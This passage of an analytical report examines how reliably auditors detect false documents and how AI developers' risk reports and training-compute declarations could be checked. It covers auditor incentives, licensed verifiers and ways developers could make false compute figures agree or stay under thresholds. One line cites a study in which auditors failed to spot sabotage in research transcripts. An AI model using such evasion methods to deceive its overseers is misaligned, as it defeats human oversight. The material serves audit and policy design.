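Individual scores in the passport study ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Because such differences are stable across tests, White and colleagues recommend that employers choose staff by testing them on the work itself. An agency hiring AI auditors could test applicants on reports it knew to be sound or false. The scores would be a rough measure of an applicant's ability to detect false reports, but a better one than a CV.

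### Checklists

A red-flags questionnaire asks auditors to look for circumstances that often accompany fraud, such as managers whose bonuses depend on the company's results. In *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud*, Pincus (1989) had auditors assess a case with or without one. Those who used the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform range of warning signs, but when the case was a real fraud, they rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it.

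In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave auditors a case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. Auditors with a standard checklist again rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Auditors who received a standard list of audit procedures also designed less effective plans for finding the fraud than those who had to devise their own.

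A likely explanation is that most companies, including fraudulent ones, show few of the warning signs on a general list. An auditor who answers "no" to 30 questions and "yes" to three may conclude that the company is fairly safe, although two of the three "yes" answers should have alarmed them. Auditors may also assume that the list covers everything worth asking.

Checklists should work better for finding omissions. California's SB 53 specifies what a transparency report must contain, so a reviewer can check for each item without judging anyone's honesty. But the developer can use the same list when writing the report, so its completeness is not evidence that it is truthful.

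### Second readers and pooled judgements

A second reviewer can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the two verdicts are combined. The table below assumes that each reviewer has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that 10 reports in 1,000 are false.

| Rule for flagging a report | False reports caught | Sound reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
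|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Either of two flags it | 96% | 19% | 5% |
| Both of two flag it | 64% | 1% | 39% |
| At least two of three flag it | 90% | 3% | 24% |

A majority vote of three reviewers is better than a single reviewer on every measure, but it costs three times as much. Having a third reviewer read only the reports on which the first two disagree would give the same result at lower cost. With these figures, fewer than one report in five would need a third reading.

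Reviewers can also average their ratings of how suspicious a document is, which preserves more information than a vote. If *n* equally good reviewers do this, their joint discriminability is:

d′ (panel) = d′ (one reviewer) × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the reviewers' errors of judgement. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. One reviewer with the rates above has a d′ of 2.12. Two such reviewers together reach 3.0 if their errors are independent, but only about 2.4 if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, a panel of any size could do no better than two independent reviewers.

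It therefore makes sense to choose a second reader who is likely to make different mistakes. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo et al., 2007) tested this at a Spanish medical journal. Adding a statistician to the usual reviewers improved the quality of the final papers, while suggesting that reviewers use a checklist of reporting guidelines had no clear effect. The study measured the quality of the papers, not the number of errors that reviewers caught. For an AI evaluation report on biological risks, the equivalent would be to pair a biologist with someone who knows how software scores a model's answers.

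The second reader also has to read the document, which the Nimrod's independent adviser failed to do. When each reader assumes another has done the work, two signatures may be less reliable than one. If each reader had to write down a verdict before seeing anyone else's, it would be harder to hide not having read the document. Readers can still discuss the document afterwards, and White and colleagues cite evidence that people match faces more accurately when they decide in groups.

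### Judging people's statements

Auditors also interview staff, and some may overestimate how well they can tell when a person is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering more than 24,000 judges, who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges correctly classified 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths, or 54 per cent of statements overall. People whose jobs supposedly made them experts, such as police officers, did no better than others.

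A false-alarm rate of 39 per cent makes this skill almost useless when lies are rare. If 10 of 1,000 statements by a developer's staff were lies, an auditor with these rates would recognise about 5 of them and mistake 386 true statements for lies. About 1.2 per cent of the statements the auditor judged to be lies would be lies, compared with 1 per cent of statements chosen at random.

Instruction may help auditors somewhat. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2017), Hobson, Mayew and colleagues had experienced auditors listen to chief executives answering questions about their companies' results, some of which were later found to be fraudulent. The researchers told some of the auditors that signs of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying something one doesn't believe, could help them detect deception. These auditors judged the executives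 more accurately than the others did.

That method has limited use with AI developers' documents. Several people usually edit a system card, and a written sentence has no tone of voice. The method could help in interviews, but only if the speaker knows that what they are saying is false. An engineer who sincerely repeats a colleague's invented figure would show no discomfort.

Auditors can judge what people tell them more accurately by comparing it with evidence. In *Strategic use of evidence during police interviews* (2006), Hartwig and colleagues had Swedish police trainees question people about a staged theft. Some trainees had been taught to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given a full account, so that liars were more likely to contradict it. These trainees judged about 85 per cent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the others. An AI auditor who already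 had a training run's logs could likewise ask an engineer to describe the run before mentioning the logs. This works only if the logs come from a source the engineer could not alter.

### From other fields to AI auditors

Direct evidence about AI auditors is scarce, so any estimate of their reliability depends on an argument like this one:

1. Checking an AI developer's documents is similar to the tasks in these studies.
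2. AI auditors work under similar conditions.
3. AI auditors have no relevant skill that the people in these studies lacked.
4. Therefore, AI auditors will also miss a large share of false documents.

The tasks may be less similar than claimed, because an AI auditor may ask for more data, while a passport officer has only two faces to compare and most journal reviewers see only the manuscript. Carlisle's results with and without patient data suggest that access to more data can make a large difference.

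This objection holds for audits with real access to a company's records, but not for members of the public or officials who have only the published report. Access alone is also not enough. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had transcripts of the whole research process and still could not reliably recognise sabotage in 90 minutes. An auditor must also know what to ask for, and a developer that has falsified a report may falsify the data behind it.

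AI audits differ from the tasks studied mainly in how long they last. Illinois's yearly audits could last weeks, so error rates from four-second decisions don't apply to them. The findings about financial auditors carry over better, because their work also lasts weeks and they still cut corners when budgets are tight. Tests before a model's release are often much shorter. Longer audits also don't stop auditors from expecting honesty after a run of honest reports. The tendencies to trust too much and to skip steps under pressure carry over to AI auditing, but the size of either effect there is unknown.

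It would be wrong to assume that AI auditors would score the same as students, because the auditors are specialists. Specialist examiners of faces and handwriting outperform laypeople, and many AI auditors have trained or tested models themselves, so they could be expected to notice a result that no real model could produce. But the medical reviewers who missed two thirds of the planted errors were also specialists, and knowing medicine is different from having practised finding false papers and learned which of one's judgements were wrong. Almost no AI auditor can have had this kind of practice, because so few documents are known to be false.

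Technical knowledge should help auditors most against honest mistakes and careless inventions. It helps less against deliberate falsification, because anyone who could write a convincing false report about a model knows at least as much about it as the auditor. Clients can't tell whether an auditor resembles the seven passport examiners or the 24 reviewers until someone tests that auditor on documents known to be false.

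## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Testing auditors on documents known to be false would show which of them can find a problem, but not which of them would report it if the company paying for the audit wanted it left out.

### Finding a problem and reporting it

A false claim survives an audit if the auditor doesn't notice it, or if the auditor notices it and keeps quiet. The hit rate of the whole audit is therefore a product:

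hit rate = chance of finding a false claim × chance of reporting it once found

If an auditor finds 80 per cent of the false claims in developers' risk reports but reports only half of those, the hit rate is 40 per cent. Training the auditor to find every false claim would raise it only to 50 per cent, because a skilled auditor can leave out findings as easily as an unskilled one. Reporting everything already found would raise it to 80 per cent.

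An auditor can also decide not to look for a problem. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model's safety filter fails in Portuguese can test it only in English, then truthfully report no failures. This counts as a failure to detect, but training in testing wouldn't prevent it, because the auditor already knew where to look.

The passport officers and journal reviewers in the earlier experiments had nothing to gain by hiding a fake, so their scores mostly measure how well they detect fakes. Readers of a commercial audit see only the final report, so they can't tell whether an auditor missed a problem or concealed it. To find out, someone has to repeat the measurements independently and check whether the auditor's reports change when the client no longer controls the fee, as a team of economists did in India.

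### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water emissions, and sent the results to the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

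Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of taking and analysing samples.
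- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of these plants, and had not warned the auditors that they might do so.

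Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
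|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

Carelessness alone would not have produced such a cluster. Across all pollutants, auditors paid by the plants falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Many of these auditors had probably not taken all the samples. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

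Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some plants in both groups never filed a report, and adjusting for this reduced the fall to 19 points. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not chosen or paid them. A firm presumably had the same skills at both kinds of plant, so this is good evidence that incentives caused much of the false reporting.

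Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, though this estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the Board punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits of AI developers might likewise change little if regulators acted only on the worst findings.

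The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat checks together, so they could not measure the effect of each separately. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, auditors' pollution readings under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other group. This suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own, but something else may have changed at the same time. The experiment was also too short to show whether auditors would eventually have colluded with the people who checked them.

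An AI audit would be harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions. Anyone with the right equipment can sample the same chimney two weeks later and compare the reading with a legal limit. An agency could have a second evaluator rerun a fifth of the tests in an AI audit if the developer kept the same version of the model available. The agency could not so easily check the auditor's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable, because two honest experts might disagree.

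### What factory auditors report

Many multinational companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan received a certificate for meeting a respected standard on working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing firm at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the multinational buyer paid, and 4 per cent fewer when the audit team included someone who had audited the same factory before.

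Teams also reported about 0.14 more violations for each additional auditing-skills course their best-trained member had taken, or roughly one more for every seven courses. A graduate degree made no reliable difference. Teams with longer experience reported more violations, but each extra year added less than the one before. All-female teams reported about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 per cent more. Announcing a visit in advance, which gives a factory time to hide problems, did not reliably change the number reported.

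Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, which rules out the explanation that lenient auditors visited better factories. But the study was observational, and nobody measured the true number of violations. A factory may have had fewer violations when it paid for its own audit. In *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), the researchers argue that their findings support rotating auditors and not letting the audited organisation pay them.

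The 8 per cent effect is far smaller than the effect in Gujarat. One likely reason is that all the factory auditors worked for a large firm whose other clients included the buyers, and the buyers wanted to know about violations. In Gujarat, the Board considered the audits useless and hardly reviewed them. Letting the audited company pay may therefore do less damage when someone else reads the report and can punish a false one.

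### The case against developer-paid auditors

These findings support the following argument about AI audits:

1. A developer chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire somebody else next time.
2. A critical report may delay the developer's product, put off customers or lead to a penalty.
3. The developer will therefore prefer an auditor it expects to be lenient.
4. Auditors know this and need the work.
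5. No other reward or penalty is strong enough to outweigh this pressure.
6. Auditors will therefore leave out or soften some of the problems they could report.

In most AI audits today, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. Illinois will prohibit auditors from having a financial interest in the developers they audit, but developers will still hire them.

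The third premise is less certain, because a developer may want to learn about a dangerous fault before its customers do. Outsiders may also insist on an audit. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute promoting independent audits, expects insurers and large business customers to do so, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to want a strict auditor, unlike a customer that only needs a certificate for its files.

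Most replies to the argument concern the fifth premise. Defenders of paid auditing point out that an auditor's signature is worth nothing once people stop believing it. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But a reputation for leniency also attracted clients there, and a reputation for accuracy depends on outsiders discovering mistakes. Outsiders rarely learn whether an AI developer's report was false, so they may take years to find out which auditors are too lenient.

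A government could also license auditors and withdraw the licences of those who file false reports, but this threat is weak if nobody checks the auditors' work. Gujarat licensed auditors this way, yet the false reports continued until somebody began repeating the measurements.

Legal liability would make auditors pay for some of the harm they fail to prevent, but its effect depends on how much they have to pay. Scholl notes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Lenders and shareholders bear much of the cost of bad accounting, but a failed AI audit could harm people who had never dealt with the developer or the auditor.

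Even an auditor that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in one report that its work with such models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, says stricter security will make access harder to get. Paying auditors from a public fund would stop them depending on developers for money, but developers could still refuse them access unless a law required them to grant it.

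The argument is a good reason to expect some under-reporting by AI auditors, but how much is unknown because nobody has repeated a large sample of their tests. The under-reporting could be closer to the factory auditors' 8 per cent or to the level found in Gujarat.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are evidence against relying on reputation and licensing to keep auditors honest. The largest agencies had long histories and expert staff, and US regulators formally recognised them. They still gave their highest grade to bundles of risky home loans that later lost much of their value.

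In Scholl's account, banks made the loans, combined them into securities and paid an agency to rate each one. If an analyst thought a security did not deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused would lose business immediately, while one that inflated its ratings might not be penalized for a decade, and the penalties would not threaten its survival.

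Honest error is another possible explanation. The agencies had little experience of how such securities would perform if house prices fell nationwide, so their models might have been wrong even if investors had paid for the ratings. If so, better models would have helped more than changing who paid.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that error was not the whole explanation. Griffin and Tang compared two teams in one agency that both assessed collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of loans or other debts). The team that monitored existing securities made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Some people in the agency therefore seem to have understood the risk better than its published ratings showed. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same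 companies from an agency paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

In 2008, New York's Attorney General reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. This made it harder for a bank to withhold the fee over a bad rating, but the bank could still choose which agency to use next. A similar rule for AI audits would protect the auditor's fee for the current audit, but the developer could still hire a different auditor for the next one.

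### How AI evaluators are paid now

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, says there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Their sources of income differ. METR relies on donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free access and computing. It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people working on the evaluation had close personal relationships with people at these companies.

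Brundage's institute, which has a different rule on donations, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents these donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. The donations may also give the institute a reason to avoid offending people at those companies, although it promotes audits and does not depend on developers for contracts.

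Consulting firms work on commercial terms. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Another part of Anthropic was already working with Accenture to promote its AI tools to companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They list other risks, including assessors who depend on a single client, own shares in a developer or later take a job there.

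Avoiding all these ties would be difficult. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses system safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies during their careers. A rule excluding everyone with a past connection could leave only auditors who know too little to find the problems.

It is also unclear who will pay as demand grows. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that recent promises to use outside evaluators don't settle how to fund them, how much access they will have or whom they will report to. Evaluators may also find a problem and be unable to publish it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed letting evaluators publish their findings, with Anthropic keeping the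 right to remove security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information. He ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Anthropic would decide what to remove.

AI developers also buy security certificates and reports, including SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's security controls work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing these reports, of supplying "fraudulent" ones. According to Sherry's article *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine *Inc.*, the anonymous writer claimed that Delve had invented evidence of board meetings and tests for hundreds of clients. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that audit conclusions were written before the period under review had ended.

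Delve denies the claims, which remain unproven. It has said publicly that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. If the claims are true, source confirmation would not have exposed the problem, because the auditors really had signed the reports.

### Internal audit

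A developer can also audit itself. Internal auditors check whether an organisation controls its risks, and they report to the board of directors so that the managers they assess cannot easily silence them. Large banks and listed companies have used internal auditors for decades.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three ways to staff such a function. A developer could employ the whole team, hire an outside firm to do everything, or appoint its own chief auditor and bring in outside specialists. They favour the third option for its flexibility, because the chief auditor could see the most sensitive material and give the specialists access in stages. A fully internal team would protect secrets better but look less independent.

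Internal auditors could check whether tests of a model's dangerous abilities are sound, whether security systems would detect someone stealing the model, and whether managers can overrule a decision to delay a release. Checking the tests takes the most expertise, and the results go out of date fastest. Checking how managers make decisions is cheaper, and the results last longer. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance yet covered company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks.

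Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal audit could satisfy this requirement, and internal auditors would have less trouble getting access than outside evaluators do. But the company would still pay the auditors and control their careers. Reporting to the board protects them from managers only if the board wants to hear bad news, and it gives the public no assurance unless somebody publishes the findings.

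### Licensed verifiers

Some AI policy experts want governments to license private bodies to check developers. Gillian Hadfield, a law scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this in 2023, and Fathom has promoted another. Under Fathom's plan, the government sets the safety outcomes developers must achieve and licenses verifiers to judge whether they have. Developers who volunteer for certification get partial protection from legal liability. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

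Supporters say this would separate political decisions from technical ones, with elected officials deciding how much risk is acceptable and specialists deciding how to measure it. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests, which could be valuable in a field whose methods go out of date quickly. Protection from liability would give developers a reason to accept scrutiny they could otherwise refuse. An agency with few technical staff might also find it easier to supervise several verifiers than to test every model itself.

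Scholl objects that verifiers would compete to please developers. A developer would prefer the faster and cheaper of two licensed verifiers, as long as both met the government's minimum. He doubts customers would correct this, because some would see light oversight as a sign that a company was concentrating on useful features. Hadfield and Clark's version lets verifiers impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client, and he also criticises Fathom's version for leaving this power out. The protection from liability could make matters worse if verifiers were lenient, since a developer would have less to lose from a fault its verifier overlooked.

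Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. The Gujarat experiment suggests a solution, because auditors there could not compete for plants but could earn more in the second year by being accurate. A government could likewise assign verifiers to developers and pay the more accurate ones a bonus or give them more work.

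An agency that assigned verifiers to AI developers would need a way to measure the verifiers' accuracy. It could have a second team repeat some of each verifier's tests, or give verifiers proficiency tests like those that laboratories take. Verifiers would also need time to learn how each developer's systems work, so annual rotation might waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. California's new scheme for designating verifiers does not require developers to hire one, so an agency there would need further legal powers before it could assign them.

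## Verifying a compute declaration

Even an auditor with no reason to please the developer can accept a false compute declaration if it looks plausible. But auditors can check the declaration with more confidence than most of what developers publish, because it is a single number that can be calculated in two separate ways.

### Two estimates of the same number

One formula starts from the model and its training data:

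compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

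The formula leaves out some computation, mainly comparing the tokens in a passage with each other, which takes more computation as the passage gets longer. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Counting the wrong parameters can cause a bigger error. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only these active parameters.

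The other formula starts from the chips:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieved. It is typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations.

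Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Chips usually run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a declaration that names the chip but not the number format could be wrong by a factor of two.

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found they differed by a factor of about 1.4. Earlier research they cite found differences of up to a factor of two. Some disagreement is therefore normal even when everyone is honest.

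The two formulas also require different evidence. Developers often treat the size of a model and its training data as trade secrets, whereas a cloud company may be able to confirm how many chips a developer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula for regulators because it protects such secrets, is simple to apply and works with any training method. But it counts everything the chips did, so if a developer trained one model while running another on the same chips, the formula can't separate them.

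A regulator is unlikely to receive complete chip records, because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages instead of a log for every chip. That would be more practical, but the reviewer would be in a similar position to Carlisle when he had only a summary of a medical trial, because a copied or invented block of chip records would not show up in an average.

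### Why honest totals differ

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers how to measure training compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers may estimate their compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. They must also keep records of how they calculated it.

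A 30 per cent margin matters most near a legal threshold. If the margin applies to the true total, a developer that used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9.8 × 10^24, just below the European threshold, without exceeding the permitted error. Two acceptable estimates of the same total can also differ by a factor of almost 1.9 if one is 30 per cent too high and the other 30 per cent too low.

Developers can also disagree about which computation to count. For example, a developer might use 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on a model's original training run and 1.5 × 10^24 on later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. It might also use 1.2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data with an older model and 0.9 × 10^24 on an abandoned run.

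| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Original run only | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Original run and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| The above and synthetic data generation | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| The above and the abandoned run | 1.16 × 10^25 |

This developer is over the European threshold only if the compute used to generate its synthetic data is counted. The AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and its recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the methods that make a model more capable before release. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but recommend leaving out that compute if the data could be reused for other models. They argue that a developer who makes such data should not have a higher total than one who buys it, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which texts a model wrote. They wrote their study for the Commission as outside experts, so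 their recommendation does not bind it.

Under the proposed rule, computation counts toward the total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the current state of that model. Reinforcement learning does both, so it counts. Failed experiments do neither, because nothing from them reaches the finished model. A crashed run would be harder to classify if engineers restarted it from a saved version, because the work done before the save contributed to the model.

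Combining models raises similar problems. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and uses them as the starting point for one mixture-of-experts model, the total could be 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, mostly for practicality. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. When a developer joins separately trained models after training, they recommend adding up the compute of every component.

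Later stages of training also account for a growing share of total compute. Erben and colleagues found that reinforcement learning to improve reasoning took up a significant share of the compute for one of DeepSeek's models, and that other companies had shared few details about this stage. A declaration that covers only the original training run may therefore be much too low, even if its author believes the rest is negligible.

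Before suspecting falsification, a reviewer should ask the developer to list every stage of training and the compute used in each. A developer who has stated in writing that the total includes reinforcement learning will also find it harder to claim later that it misunderstood the question.

### A declaration that contradicts itself

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It says it used 16,000 chips for 15 days, each with a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Fifteen days is about 1.3 million seconds, so the hardware formula gives:

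16,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 1,296,000 = 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This agrees with the declaration. But elsewhere in its documents the developer says that the model has 300 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (300 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate is 3.3 times the first and well over the European threshold. A reviewer can find such a conflict through a consistency check, which tests whether a document's figures agree with one another. The check requires access to both sets of figures but no special skill.

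Even if the 16,000 chips had run at full speed for all 15 days, which no real training run achieves, they would have performed only 2.05 × 10^25 operations. No level of utilisation can reconcile the two estimates, so at least one of the developer's figures must be wrong or incomplete.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap between the estimates as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. By that standard, the reviewer would ignore this conflict, even though the figures are physically impossible as stated. A fixed ratio is too crude a test by itself. A better test is to put the developer's own numbers into both formulas and work out what would have to change for the results to agree.

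The two estimates could disagree for several reasons. If the model is a mixture of experts that uses only 90 billion of its 300 billion parameters for each token, the second estimate falls to 8.1 × 10^24 and the declaration is probably sound. If the chips used 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the first estimate rises to 1.6 × 10^25, which brings the estimates closer but puts the model over the threshold. If somebody wrote 15 days when the run took 49, both estimates are about 2.7 × 10^25. The reviewer can ask for the model's architecture, the number format, and the start and end dates. These should show which explanation is right.

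Training duration is a useful clue even before the developer replies. Erben and colleagues report that the most advanced models usually take two to four months to train. A 15-day run is possible, but a run that short on so much data deserves a closer look.

They also propose that developers calculate both estimates and report the harmonic mean, a type of average that lies closer to the smaller number. Here it would be about 1.26 × 10^25, so the developer would have to notify the Commission. But a dishonest developer could avoid notifying it by lowering only the hardware estimate. If it reported a hardware estimate of 6 × 10^24 and left the other at 2.7 × 10^25, the harmonic mean would be 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A regulator should therefore resolve any large conflict between the two estimates before averaging them.

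### A declaration that agrees with itself

Suppose the developer used 15 trillion tokens but claims only 4.4 trillion. The parameter formula gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, within 4 per cent of the hardware estimate and close to the declared total. The figures in a false declaration can agree like this because a developer can use the auditor's formulas to make them up.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies all the figures. Detecting it requires comparing those figures with evidence the developer does not control, and several kinds of such evidence already exist.

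If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company's billing records show how many it supplied and for how long. As with a certificate, the reviewer should get these records directly from the company and not rely on the developer's copies. Suppose they show that the developer rented the 16,000 chips for 60 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the larger training run was possible. But the records don't prove that it happened, because the developer may have spent the other 45 days running its products for customers.

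Cloud records give an upper limit on the size of a training run. Erben and colleagues note that developers could evade this check by splitting a run among several cloud companies, and that it is less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission might need other governments' help to get the records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for proof.

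Electricity bills are another source of evidence. If the cluster draws 22 megawatts while training, a 15-day run uses about 7.9 gigawatt-hours and a 49-day run about 26. The AI Act already requires developers to record a model's known or estimated energy use, and an electricity bill would help auditors check whether that record is plausible. Like the cloud company's records, the bill would not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

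A reviewer can also estimate roughly how much compute a model needed from its benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to make better predictions. This check requires no confidential information. But developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so a model that performs unusually well for its declared total may be the result of better engineering. The check can help reviewers choose which declarations to examine, but it can't show that a declaration is false.

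Finally, an employee may report the lie. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work for a wide range of claims. Many engineers work on a 49-day training run on 16,000 chips, and any of them would know that it lasted longer than 15 days. A regulator can encourage such reports but can't count on receiving one.

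### Inspecting the chips

A reviewer may want to check the chips in person, to confirm that the developer has as many as it claims and has not moved any to an undeclared site. Counting servers is not enough, because some could be fake. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an indictment unsealed in March 2026 alleges that three people conspired to send restricted AI servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The replicas were allegedly meant to deceive the manufacturer during an audit in August 2025 and the US Department of Commerce during a later inspection.

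One defendant pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the second has pleaded not guilty and the third is a fugitive. The case against those two is unproven, and the manufacturer is not a defendant, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

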